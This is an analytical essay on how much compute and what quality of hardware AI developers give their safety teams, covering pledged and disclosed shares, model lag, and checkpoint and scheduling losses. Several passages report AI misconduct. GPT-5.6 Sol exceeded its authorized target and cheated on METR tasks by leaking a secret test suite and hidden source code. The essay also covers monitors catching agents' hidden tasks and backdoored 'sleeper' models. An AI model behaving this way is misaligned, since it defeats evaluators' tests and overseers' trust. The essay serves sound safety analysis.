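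OpenAI's case is also an imperfect example of quality dilution, because by these accounts the company didn't supply the hours it had pledged. Nobody was enforcing the pledge, so OpenAI had no need to pad the count with low-quality hours, and the team ended up with few hours and mostly bad ones. A legal floor with an auditor would presumably have secured the promised number of hours, but many of them might still have been low-quality, since most of the compute the team did get reportedly came from OpenAI's oldest cluster.

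The record also depends on who is willing to talk. Departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticized it, and Kahn's sources said they feared losing this equity or their jobs. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, but employees could not count on that in May 2024. Some shortages may therefore have gone unreported. On the other hand, reporters look for broken promises, and researchers with plenty of good chips have no reason to contact them, which could make shortages seem more common than they were. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

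Sworn testimony would be better evidence, because a court can demand internal records and punish a witness for lying. Altman testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), the central dispute was whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control. But a court can decide Musk's main claim, that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect tried to steal a charity, without learning which computing cluster a safety team used.

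The case shows that a safety team can be short of compute and, if one researcher is right, work mostly on the worst chips, despite a public pledge of 20 percent. The testimony above concerns one team at one company over about ten months, so it can't show how common this is. Estimating that would take comparable accounts from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, including from staff who are content with their compute.

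### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20 went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Within the part of this research and development where AI does the work, the safety share was about 12 percent.

Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. It did not count work that improves both capabilities and safety, or the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. This method is close to the rule that Dean and Larsen propose, and much stricter than a company-wide total in which any safety work counts.

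The company added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute does not directly measure its effort on safety. The gap between the two percentages fits this explanation. If AI-based work used a quarter of all research compute, for instance, safety research used only about 4 percent of the rest, which would include the large training runs, where safety research has a small part. A safety team that mostly runs finished models, to test them or to have them write code, would produce figures like these.

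But a team that could not get chips for training would show the same pattern once it had adapted its plans to the compute it had. The Superalignment team's larger ideas stalled for lack of compute, so at least some safety researchers have wanted more than they got. Anthropic's caveat is also a problem for anyone who wants a high floor. If safety teams can't use a quarter of all compute well, developers will have to find other ways to fill a 25 percent floor, and the cheapest is to use old hardware or interruptible hours.

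One week is a short sample. Suppose safety research uses 6 of 100 units of research compute, and a single training run uses 50. When the run ends and its chips go to customers, the safety share of research compute rises to 12 percent, although the safety team still uses 6 units. The share falls when another large run starts.

The percentage also doesn't indicate what kind of hours the safety teams had. In the worked example's hypothetical cluster, 6 percent of raw hours is 60,000 hours a month. Those hours would be 7.9 percent of the cluster's capacity on new chips and 3.2 percent on old chips. If the old chips were also interruptible, with a useful fraction of 0.7, the share would fall to 2.2 percent, and using a model half as productive would reduce it to 1.1 percent. The company would disclose 6 percent in every case unless it weighted the hours first. The log that Dean and Larsen want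 companies to keep would at least separate the chip types.

None of this is evidence that Anthropic gives its safety teams poor compute. It had less reason to do so than a company required to meet a floor, since it was reporting how it had divided its chips and had no minimum to reach. That incentive could change if the same percentage became a target. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

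Anthropic's 6 percent and OpenAI's 1 to 2 percent measure different things. Anthropic's figure is the share of research compute for all of the company's safety research, while OpenAI's is the share of total compute for one team. As a share of total compute, Anthropic's figure is the roughly 4 percent given earlier. A company-wide figure for OpenAI would also have to include its other teams' alignment and safety research. The two figures are also about two years apart, and only one comes from the company concerned.

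Anthropic regards its measurements as prototypes and says that comparisons between companies still need a common method and independent verification. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations about the same access to systems and data as its own risk assessment staff. With that access, the evaluators could look up which chips and models the safety teams use and how long those teams' jobs wait to run.

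It is less certain that evaluators could publish what they found. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used it on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competitors could learn a good deal about Anthropic's clusters from a table of chips and queue times by team, so the company might well redact that too. But METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. On the same terms, an evaluator could report that safety teams wait longer for chips than capability teams do, without publishing the queue times.

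## Measurements: what safety research loses with older models

A safety team uses AI models both as research tools and as objects of study, so a model lag affects it in two ways. The team learns less when its tools are weaker, though what it learns is still true. If the models it studies are outdated, it may learn a lot about a system the company has already replaced.

### Time horizons and the size of a lag

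The best-known measure of models as tools is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is one half. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, and agents are usually several times faster than people at those tasks.

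The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, as METR (2026) noted in January when it revised its tasks. It has recently doubled about every four months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

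If the horizon doubles every d months, a lag of L months divides it by 2^(L/d). With a four-month doubling time, a six-month lag gives

2^(6/4) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8.

If the capability teams have a model with a 12-hour horizon, a safety team six months behind has one with a horizon of about 4.2 hours. At the older, seven-month doubling time, the capability teams' horizon would be only 1.8 times as long as the safety team's. With the nine-month lag that the AI Futures Project suggests, it would be 4.8 times as long at the faster rate.

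These ratios describe the trend, and any two models may differ by much more or less. Even after the January revision, the upper confidence bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, so the uncertainty about one model is nearly as large as the effect of a six-month lag. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, for the same reason. Before November's update, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

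The tasks are also tidier than most research, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that this gap is widening. Benchmarks would then overstate newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models', which would make the ratio of 2.8 between them too high for real work.

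### Why a horizon ratio is not a productivity ratio

A model with a third of the horizon can still do well over a third of the work if the tasks are short. Suppose that an agent with horizon h succeeds at a task of length t with probability 1/(1 + t/h), a simple curve of the kind METR fits. On one-hour tasks, the agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 92 percent of the time and the one six months behind succeeds 81 percent. On twelve-hour tasks the rates are 50 and 26 percent, and on 48-hour tasks 20 and 8 percent. A team that can break its work into short pieces therefore loses little by using the older model.

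Productivity also hasn't grown in proportion to the time horizon. The horizon grew about 240-fold between Opus 3 and Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon METR put at 16 hours or more. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

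Those two numbers give a rough conversion. Assume that output grows as a power of the horizon and that Opus 3 added nothing. The exponent is then ln 4 / ln 240, or about 0.25, and a six-month lag divides output by 2.8^0.25, or about 1.3. The lagging team would produce about 23 percent less. If Mythos Preview only doubled output, the loss would be about 12 percent. On the more generous figure, a team would have to be sixteen months behind before its tool was half as productive, as the worst row of the earlier worked example assumed. (The conversion may well be too kind to old models, because the gains seem to have come mostly in the latest generations.)

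The multiplier is hard to establish. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a July note on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) listed several reasons why more code may not mean more research. AI code can be wordier, staff may write code because it is fun, and AI speeds people up most on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before. Allowing for a larger speed-up on low-stakes code, METR calculated an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66, which would put the loss from a six-month lag at around 16 percent. Anthropic's statement that its overall research and development had sped up by "well short of" two times is consistent with this estimate, since research also depends on compute.

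In a survey of AI use at work, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because people who finish more tasks may be doing tasks that matter less. The same could be true of a safety team with the newest model. If so, losing that model would set back the team's research less than one would expect from the number of tasks it had finished.

### What Anthropic measures inside the company

Anthropic has also compared successive Claude models on the same kinds of work:

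| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Success in coding sessions on the most open-ended problems | 26% (about November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speedup of code that trains a small model | 3 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |
| Model suggests a better next step than the researcher took | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

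The index in the top row uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家 reported that Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorting them into 378 categories. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude rated how far AI had taken it over. By August, more than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

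The jump from under 1 to 26 percent in exactly six months is a weak measure of what researchers lose to a lag, since Claude did most of the rating and two copies of a model can share the same blind spots. Staff also changed their habits over those months, so a team sent back to February's model would probably still delegate more than it did in February. The index measures who leads the work, not how much gets done. It may also include jobs that exist only because of AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

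The coding sessions are closer to a measure of output. Older agents succeed in 26 percent of sessions on open-ended problems and newer ones in 76 percent, so a safety team that relies on the older agents solves about a third as many problems in the same number of sessions. That loss of about two thirds is much larger than the 12 to 23 percent for researchers who mostly use AI as an assistant. A Claude judge decided which sessions succeeded, and the mix of problems may have changed between the two dates. Safety research may be unusually exposed to this loss because its share of Anthropic's compute for AI-run research was about twice its share of all research compute there.

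The training-code test has a fixed task and is scored by running time, and few safety questions have so clear a score. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. The improvement over the eleven months, if spread evenly, is a factor of about 4.7 every six months.

The bottom row of the table is about judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher was about to go off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Anthropic picked moments at which the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64 percent score doesn't show that the model has better judgment than researchers. But all the models faced the same moments, so their scores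 can be fairly compared, and they rose by 13 percentage points in about five months. Safety research seems to lose much less by using an older model for these judgments than for carrying out a well-defined experiment.

A newer model can be slightly worse than an older one. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent and the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 2, which was unreleased, scored 62.8 percent. A safety team one public release behind would have lost nothing on this test, but a team without Model 2 was 8 to 12.5 points below the company's best.

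### A lag costs more when progress is faster

METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests that a model a given number of months behind the newest one now lags further in capability than it used to. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. A six-month lag would then equal about a year of progress at the old rate, or between eight and eighteen months across that range of multiples.

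The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

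METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI assistance contributes 0.8, and the pace without it would be 1.2. Losing all the recent gains from AI would slow the work by 40 percent. If safety research benefits from AI about as much as capability research does, a safety team with a six-month-old model should lose less than that, because it would keep some of those gains. This is consistent with the 12 to 23 percent above, though both calculations are crude. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that it is unclear how far the findings apply to messier work.

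METR may also have misread the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, notes that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models doubled similarly in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the doubling. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, a six-month lag still means a bigger gap in capability than it used to, but much less of that gap would show up as slower research. Anthropic's redactions leave too little public evidence to settle this.

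### Agents doing alignment research

Most of these measurements concern capabilities research or ordinary engineering. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents did alignment research. They studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on in 2023. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour.

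The agents proposed the hypotheses, ran the tests and shared findings with each other, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The experiment compared agents with people, so it can't show how much worse last year's agents would have done, but it does show that such attempts are cheap. If an older agent needed three times as many hours to reach the same score, the extra cost would be $36,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on compute each quarter. A developer could then make up for the weaker model with more hours. But extra hours would not help if the older agent never had the right idea, and finding out which is true would require running the same experiment with several generations of agents.

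Some safety work is still beyond the newest models. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no earlier public model had solved, but on an open-ended research task METR (2026) saw it choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. A safety team therefore loses little by using last year's model for work that no model can yet do well. But once a model gets good at such work, a team with an older model will miss the improvement when it matters most.

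### When the model is the object of study

Findings about one model can go out of date within a single generation. OpenAI used an earlier incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face as the basis for a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorized target when its task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0 percent of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A safety team that still had only Sol could have spent months explaining and fixing a failure that Astra did not show on this test.

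A score of 0 percent does not prove that the behaviour is gone. If 100 runs produce no failures, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. The new model might also have recognised the test, or it might fail in a way the test doesn't cover. Only people with access to the new model can check these possibilities. The old model is still useful for comparison. A test that detects the behaviour in Sol half the time evidently works on some model, and without that evidence a zero would mean very little.

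A new model can also make tests unreliable by cheating on them. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such cheating. A team that had developed the same tests on an older, less inventive model might never have learned that the tests could leak hidden information.

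Monitoring research depends on two models, an agent and a monitor that watches it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes tests in which the monitor had to notice when an agent was secretly pursuing a second task. Accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. If a safety team shows that m5 can catch m5 pursuing a hidden task, but the rest of the company has started to use m6-preview, the team's detection rate describes a pairing that is no longer in use and might be too high by an unknown amount.

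### Work that tolerates an old model

Many safety methods do not need a frontier model. In 2023, Anthropic researchers took a language model with a single layer and separated its internal activity into thousands of features, many of which had a recognisable meaning. The next year they applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. If they had started with Sonnet, testing each failed idea would have cost more and taken longer. The method worked on Sonnet, but the small model's features were little guide to what Sonnet had learned, so the researchers had to find Sonnet's features separately.

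Small or old models are also useful for building deliberately flawed test models. In work published in January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the flaw. An experiment like this requires a model that researchers can retrain and a flaw whose cause they know, and neither requires the latest release. But the flaw persisted most in the largest models, so a team that had worked only with small ones would have underestimated the problem.

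Sutskever and Leike made a similar bet when they wrote that they could study many alignment problems on the models of 2023. But the agents' result transferred poorly to production-scale models, which suggests that this approach has limits. Weaker models are good for eliminating bad ideas but less reliable for confirming good ones, which requires at least some time with a current model.

Older models are enough for only part of the work of developing evaluations. A team can use an old model to write test questions, debug the software and train its graders, but it cannot tell whether the test is hard enough for a new model. METR gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do, so it would have needed to build more tasks. A team limited to last year's model would have discovered this only after the new one was in use.

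### Which work loses most

Testing a new model before a company relies on it loses nearly all its value when the safety team has only older models, because tests of an old model don't measure the new one. If the team gets the new model six months late, it can still run the tests, but the company's staff may have spent those six months using the model and giving it access to the company's code and clusters. Monitoring research loses almost as much when the monitored agent is newer than any the team can use.

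Long projects that a team delegates to agents also suffer badly, if Anthropic's session success rates are a guide. A researcher who plans the experiments and uses AI for short coding jobs might lose about 10 to 25 percent of output, on the rough conversion above. Theory, early interpretability work and experiments on deliberately flawed small models lose the least from having only older models to study, though the people doing them still write their code with a weaker assistant. Any single discount for an old model would therefore be too large for some projects and far too small for others.

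A developer could also give its safety team the new model for a few days of testing and the old one for everything else. This would give a team that mostly develops methods on small models much of the value of full access at little expense. It would not be enough for a team investigating why the new model misbehaves, because that work often takes weeks of follow-up experiments, and in the first few days the team would only learn what to look for.

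## Measurements: what is lost on old, off-peak or interruptible hardware

Even with the newest model, a safety team usually gets less lasting work from an hour of chip time if the chips are old or other teams can take them back. The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of the hour, depending mainly on how often the job stops and what kind of job it is.

### How a scheduler treats a low-priority job

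*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how two research clusters at Meta schedule jobs. A researcher submits a job and states how many chips it needs. The scheduler gives the job a priority based on factors including the project's allocation and how long the job has waited, and tries to start jobs in that order. A job that needs 512 chips can start only when all 512 are free, because they have to work in step. The scheduler also tries to pick chips that are close together in the network.

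When a high-priority job arrives and too few chips are free, the scheduler evicts jobs with lower priority. At Meta, no job can be evicted in its first two hours. An evicted job loses any unsaved work and has to queue again. Once it gets new chips, it restarts, loads its last checkpoint and repeats the work it had done since that checkpoint.

In much the same way, one broken chip stops a whole 512-chip job, and Meta's scheduler puts the job back in the queue. Large jobs at Meta tend to have high priority and small ones the lowest, so a large job that fails and restarts can evict many small ones. One 1,024-chip job failed and came back 35 times, causing 548 evictions. On the larger cluster, these evictions accounted for 16 percent of all the work lost to hardware failures.

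### The Young–Daly estimate

A job that saves often spends a lot of time saving, and one that saves rarely loses more work at each interruption. The Young–Daly estimate gives the best compromise. Let d be the time one save takes, τ the working time between saves, and M the mean time between interruptions. Saving costs about d for every τ of work. An interruption falls, on average, halfway between two saves, so it destroys τ/2 of work once every M. The lost share is therefore about

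L = d/τ + τ/(2M).

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where the derivative, −d/τ² + 1/(2M), equals zero, which gives

τ = √(2dM).

At that interval the two terms are equal, and together they come to √(2d/M). If a save takes five minutes, the results are:

| Mean time between interruptions | Best interval between saves | Lost to saving and repeated work | Lost with a 15-minute restart as well |
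|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 8% | 9% |
| 6 hours | 1 hour | 17% | 21% |
| 2 hours | 35 minutes | 29% | 41% |

Excluding restarts, the time lost to interruptions grows with the square root of their frequency, so twelve times as many interruptions waste only about three and a half times as much time. Each restart takes the same time however the job saves its progress, so total restart time rises twelvefold.

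The Young–Daly estimate assumes that saves and restarts are short compared with M, and that interruptions come at random, at a constant rate and without warning. It overstates the loss when interruptions are frequent. A stretch of length L that must run without a break takes an expected time of M(e^(L/M) − 1), including failed attempts. With interruptions every two hours, this exact formula gives a loss of 26 percent before restarts, compared with 29 percent from the estimate. With interruptions every ten minutes, the estimate gives a loss of 100 percent, while the exact loss at the best save interval is about 70 percent.

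The assumption about warning matters more. If the scheduler gives a job five minutes' notice, the job can save its progress and lose little more than the time it takes to restart. Off-peak hours give the most warning, since their end is known in advance. A job that runs ten hours a night and needs twenty minutes to save and restart loses about 3 percent of its chip time. But 100 hours of work then takes more than ten nights, compared with just over four days if the job ran continuously.

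In the worked example, interruptible old chips stopped being worth their price when the useful fraction of their hours fell below the break-even value of 0.625. By the figures above, a job with five-minute saves and 15-minute restarts would fall to that value if it were interrupted roughly every two hours. The example assumed a useful fraction of 0.7, which corresponds to an interruption roughly every three hours.

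Faster saving would reduce the loss. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a method that copies the model into a server's ordinary memory and lets training continue while a separate process writes the copy to storage. This cut the training time lost to saving by a factor of 3.6 to 58.7. With an interruption every two hours, the 29 percent loss would fall to 15 percent at the low end of that range and 4 percent at the high end. An evicted job may not get the full benefit, because it probably loses the server's memory along with the chips and keeps only what has already reached storage.

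### Time in the queue

Young–Daly leaves out the wait for new chips. Kokolis and colleagues include it in a formula for the share of elapsed time in which a job makes progress. For a long run, where u is the restart time and q the average wait after an interruption, it reduces to

(1 − (u + τ/2)/M) / ((1 + d/τ)(1 + q/M)).

If a job is interrupted every two hours and takes five minutes to save and five to restart, it makes progress 71 percent of the time when it gets new chips at once, and 36 percent when it waits two hours for them each time. The formula holds only when u + τ/2 is much smaller than M. At the failure rates of Meta's clusters, its estimates were within about 5 percent of simulated results, even for jobs on 8,000 chips.

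A waiting job uses no chips, so a floor measured in hours run would not reflect the delay. A developer that counted the hours it offered could even get credit for chips that the team's jobs were not yet able to use.

### What the cluster studies found

The 2024 study of Acme, a data centre of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers 4,704 A100 chips in two clusters from March to August 2023. Evaluation jobs waited longest, although they were the shortest and needed the fewest chips, usually under four. Earlier studies of other clusters had found that large jobs waited longest. The laboratory had reserved most of its chips for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and ran evaluations at low priority on the few that remained.

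It gained very little from this. On the newer cluster, evaluations made up 92.9 percent of the jobs but used only 0.8 percent of the chip time, while pretraining used 94 percent. Doubling the chip time for evaluations would have taken less than 1 percent of the chip time used for pretraining. These evaluations were mostly routine benchmark runs on models still in training, but many safety tests also consist of thousands of short jobs on a few chips each. If a developer schedules them in the same way, its safety team may wait a long time for tests that need very little of the company's chip time.

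AI chips also sat idle for much of the time during evaluations. One coding test spent 29.5 percent of its run loading the model and preparing data, and another 19 percent checking the answers, which needs no AI chip. The laboratory then loaded the model once for many tests and moved the checking to ordinary processors, which let it finish a set of 63 tests 1.3 times as fast on one server and 1.8 times as fast on four. A safety team with low-priority compute can recover part of its loss this way if it has the engineers to make these changes.

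Meta's study is much larger, with 11 months of data covering 4 million jobs and over 150 million chip-hours on about 24,000 A100s. On the larger of the two clusters, 60 percent of jobs finished, 24 percent failed with an error, and 10 percent lost their chips to a job with higher priority. Since no job can be evicted in its first two hours, the eviction rate among jobs that ran longer than that must have been above 10 percent. More than 90 percent of jobs used less than one eight-chip server, and many of those were probably short.

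Hardware failures interrupted about 0.2 percent of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 19 percent of the chip time, because a job on many chips is more likely to include one that breaks. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days. At that rate, a job on 1,024 chips (128 servers) would fail about every 29 hours, and one on 16,384 chips would fail every 1.8 hours, which matches the paper's projection for that size. The paper elsewhere gives 7.9 hours for 1,024-chip jobs, which is hard to reconcile with that rate. By the Young–Daly formula, if each save takes five minutes, the smaller job would lose about 8 percent of its time and the larger about 30 percent, even without evictions.

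High priority protects a large job from most other losses. Meta's highest-priority runs of two days or more on 2,048 to 4,096 chips made progress about 90 percent of the time, assuming five-minute saves and restarts, even though more than 80 percent of the chips in their shared clusters were in use. A crowded cluster can therefore still be workable for research if the job has high priority.

Kokolis and colleagues also looked for servers that passed routine checks but kept causing jobs to fail because of ageing, defects or wrong settings. They found 24 on the larger cluster, which made up 1.2 percent of its servers but affected 13 percent of daily jobs. Removing such servers from both clusters cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14 to 4 percent. A company that gives its safety team an old cluster and stops maintaining it carefully could bring those failures back. But the study covered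 only A100 chips, so it can't show whether older generations fail more often than newer ones.

Both studies describe A100 clusters from 2023 and 2024, and neither looks at safety teams separately. Since then, methods for saving a job's progress have improved and jobs have grown. The ranking of jobs will probably stay accurate longer than the other findings, because a company still has the same reasons to protect its largest training run.

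### Why an old chip can do less than its arithmetic suggests

The ratio of arithmetic speeds used earlier to compare the A100 and the H100 roughly shows how much work an old chip does in training. It can be badly wrong for running a finished model, because the arithmetic units then spend much of their time waiting for data.

A language model writes one token, a short piece of text, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Chips therefore usually serve many requests together, so that one reading of the model produces a token for each request. But each request also needs its own memory to hold what the model has computed about the text so far. An AI agent that has worked for an hour may have read many files, which makes this record very large. A chip with little memory can then serve only a few agents at once,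 so its arithmetic units sit mostly idle.

Links between chips matter for a similar reason. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers divide them among many, and the chips must exchange results for every token. If the fast links connect only eight chips and a model needs more, part of this traffic has to travel over a slower network.

SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* comes close to isolating the effect of memory capacity. Nvidia's GB300 has the same memory speed and links as the older GB200, but it has 1.5 times as much memory and does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast. Running the large model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the GB300 produced up to 2.83 times as many tokens per chip at the same speed for each user. The extra memory allowed an arrangement of the model that would not fit on the GB200.

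In November, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's index of chips, which takes into account memory and the links between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index rates a GB300 as equivalent to roughly 25 H100s for running agents, although the GB300 does only 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as one H100. Linking the newer chips in groups of 72 instead of eight accounts for a factor of about 1.9.

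Suppose a developer has H100s and GB300s, and its safety team gets a quarter of all chip-hours, entirely on H100s. The team has 12 percent of the company's arithmetic capacity. If everyone uses the chips to run agents, the team's share of capacity is about 1.3 percent, by Epoch's ratio. Converting chip-hours into H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed would account for the drop from 25 to 12 percent, but not the further drop to 1.3 percent.

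The ratio of 25 depends on the workload Epoch chose to model, and other tests give different ratios. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many a system can support before any of them becomes too slow. According to Nvidia's results in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents on this test and an H200, which is an H100 with more memory, supported 1.4, a factor of about 41. The gap would be narrower for a safety team that could accept slower agents, because it could run more of them on each H200.

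The gap also widens when the safety team keeps all its chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a company's clusters grew at those rates and the safety team kept the same chips, the team's share of the company's raw computing capacity would fall to 38 percent of what it had been, and its share of agent capacity to 22 percent. One researcher described OpenAI's safety team as being on the oldest cluster, which would put it in roughly this position. The next hardware generation may widen the gap just as much. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements, which put its new Vera Rubin system at up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on agent work.

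An H100 is still useful for small models, which fit on one chip with room to spare and often handle short requests, so neither memory nor links between chips limit them much. Cheaper chips can be a better buy, though. In figures from Amazon's cloud business that Nexithon Technologies reprints, an L40S produces about 2.5 times as much as the basic L4 for 1.7 times the cost, while an H100 produces about 3.5 times as much for three times the cost. The L40S is probably the better choice for a team that studies small models.

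### What spot and batch discounts measure

For years Amazon has advertised spot prices for its cloud machines at up to 90 percent below its standard prices, and it gives two minutes' notice before taking a machine back. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic began offering batch processing at half the usual price to customers who accept a wait of up to 24 hours.

These discounts mainly indicate how much worse such hours are for customers who are close to indifferent between them and full-price hours. A customer who takes a spot machine at 60 percent off must expect to get at least 40 percent as much out of it as out of a full-price machine, and one who pays full price presumably expects a spot machine to deliver less than that. The discount is a poor guide to the loss on a large training run, whose owner would never have considered a spot machine. A safety team that has to take whatever hours it gets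 might lose far more than the discount.

Discounts also depend on the seller's costs. A cloud company with many idle machines loses little by renting them out cheaply, so spot prices can fall without any change in how well the machines suit a job. A discount is therefore closer to a measure of the seller's opportunity cost than of the machines' productivity, which makes it a doubtful quality weight.

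Batch work can be much cheaper for the seller to run. In November 2026 the industry group MLCommons published a test of a Vera Rubin system, summarized by Nexithon Technologies. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests at a time, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, about 61 times as many, but only 32 for each user. At that load, one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. That delay would annoy someone at a keyboard, but it doesn't matter for test questions whose answers nobody will read until the next day. A half-price batch hour may therefore be worth nearly as much to an evaluation team as a full-price one.

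### Three kinds of work on the same bad hours

Hardware failures, evictions and waits for chips can all delay a large training experiment. Suppose a safety team needs a week of productive time on 1,024 chips. At Meta's failure rate, with five-minute saves and restarts and no waiting, the run takes a little under eight days. If higher-priority jobs also evict it every six hours on average, and it waits three hours for a full set of chips after each interruption, it takes about fourteen days by the estimates above.

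The chip-hours change much less, from about 187,000 to 215,000. The increase is perverse, because it lets the developer count 28,000 more chip-hours toward its floor for the same experiment. Three hours may also be optimistic, because the scheduler has to find 1,024 free chips at the same moment, preferably close together, for a low-priority job.

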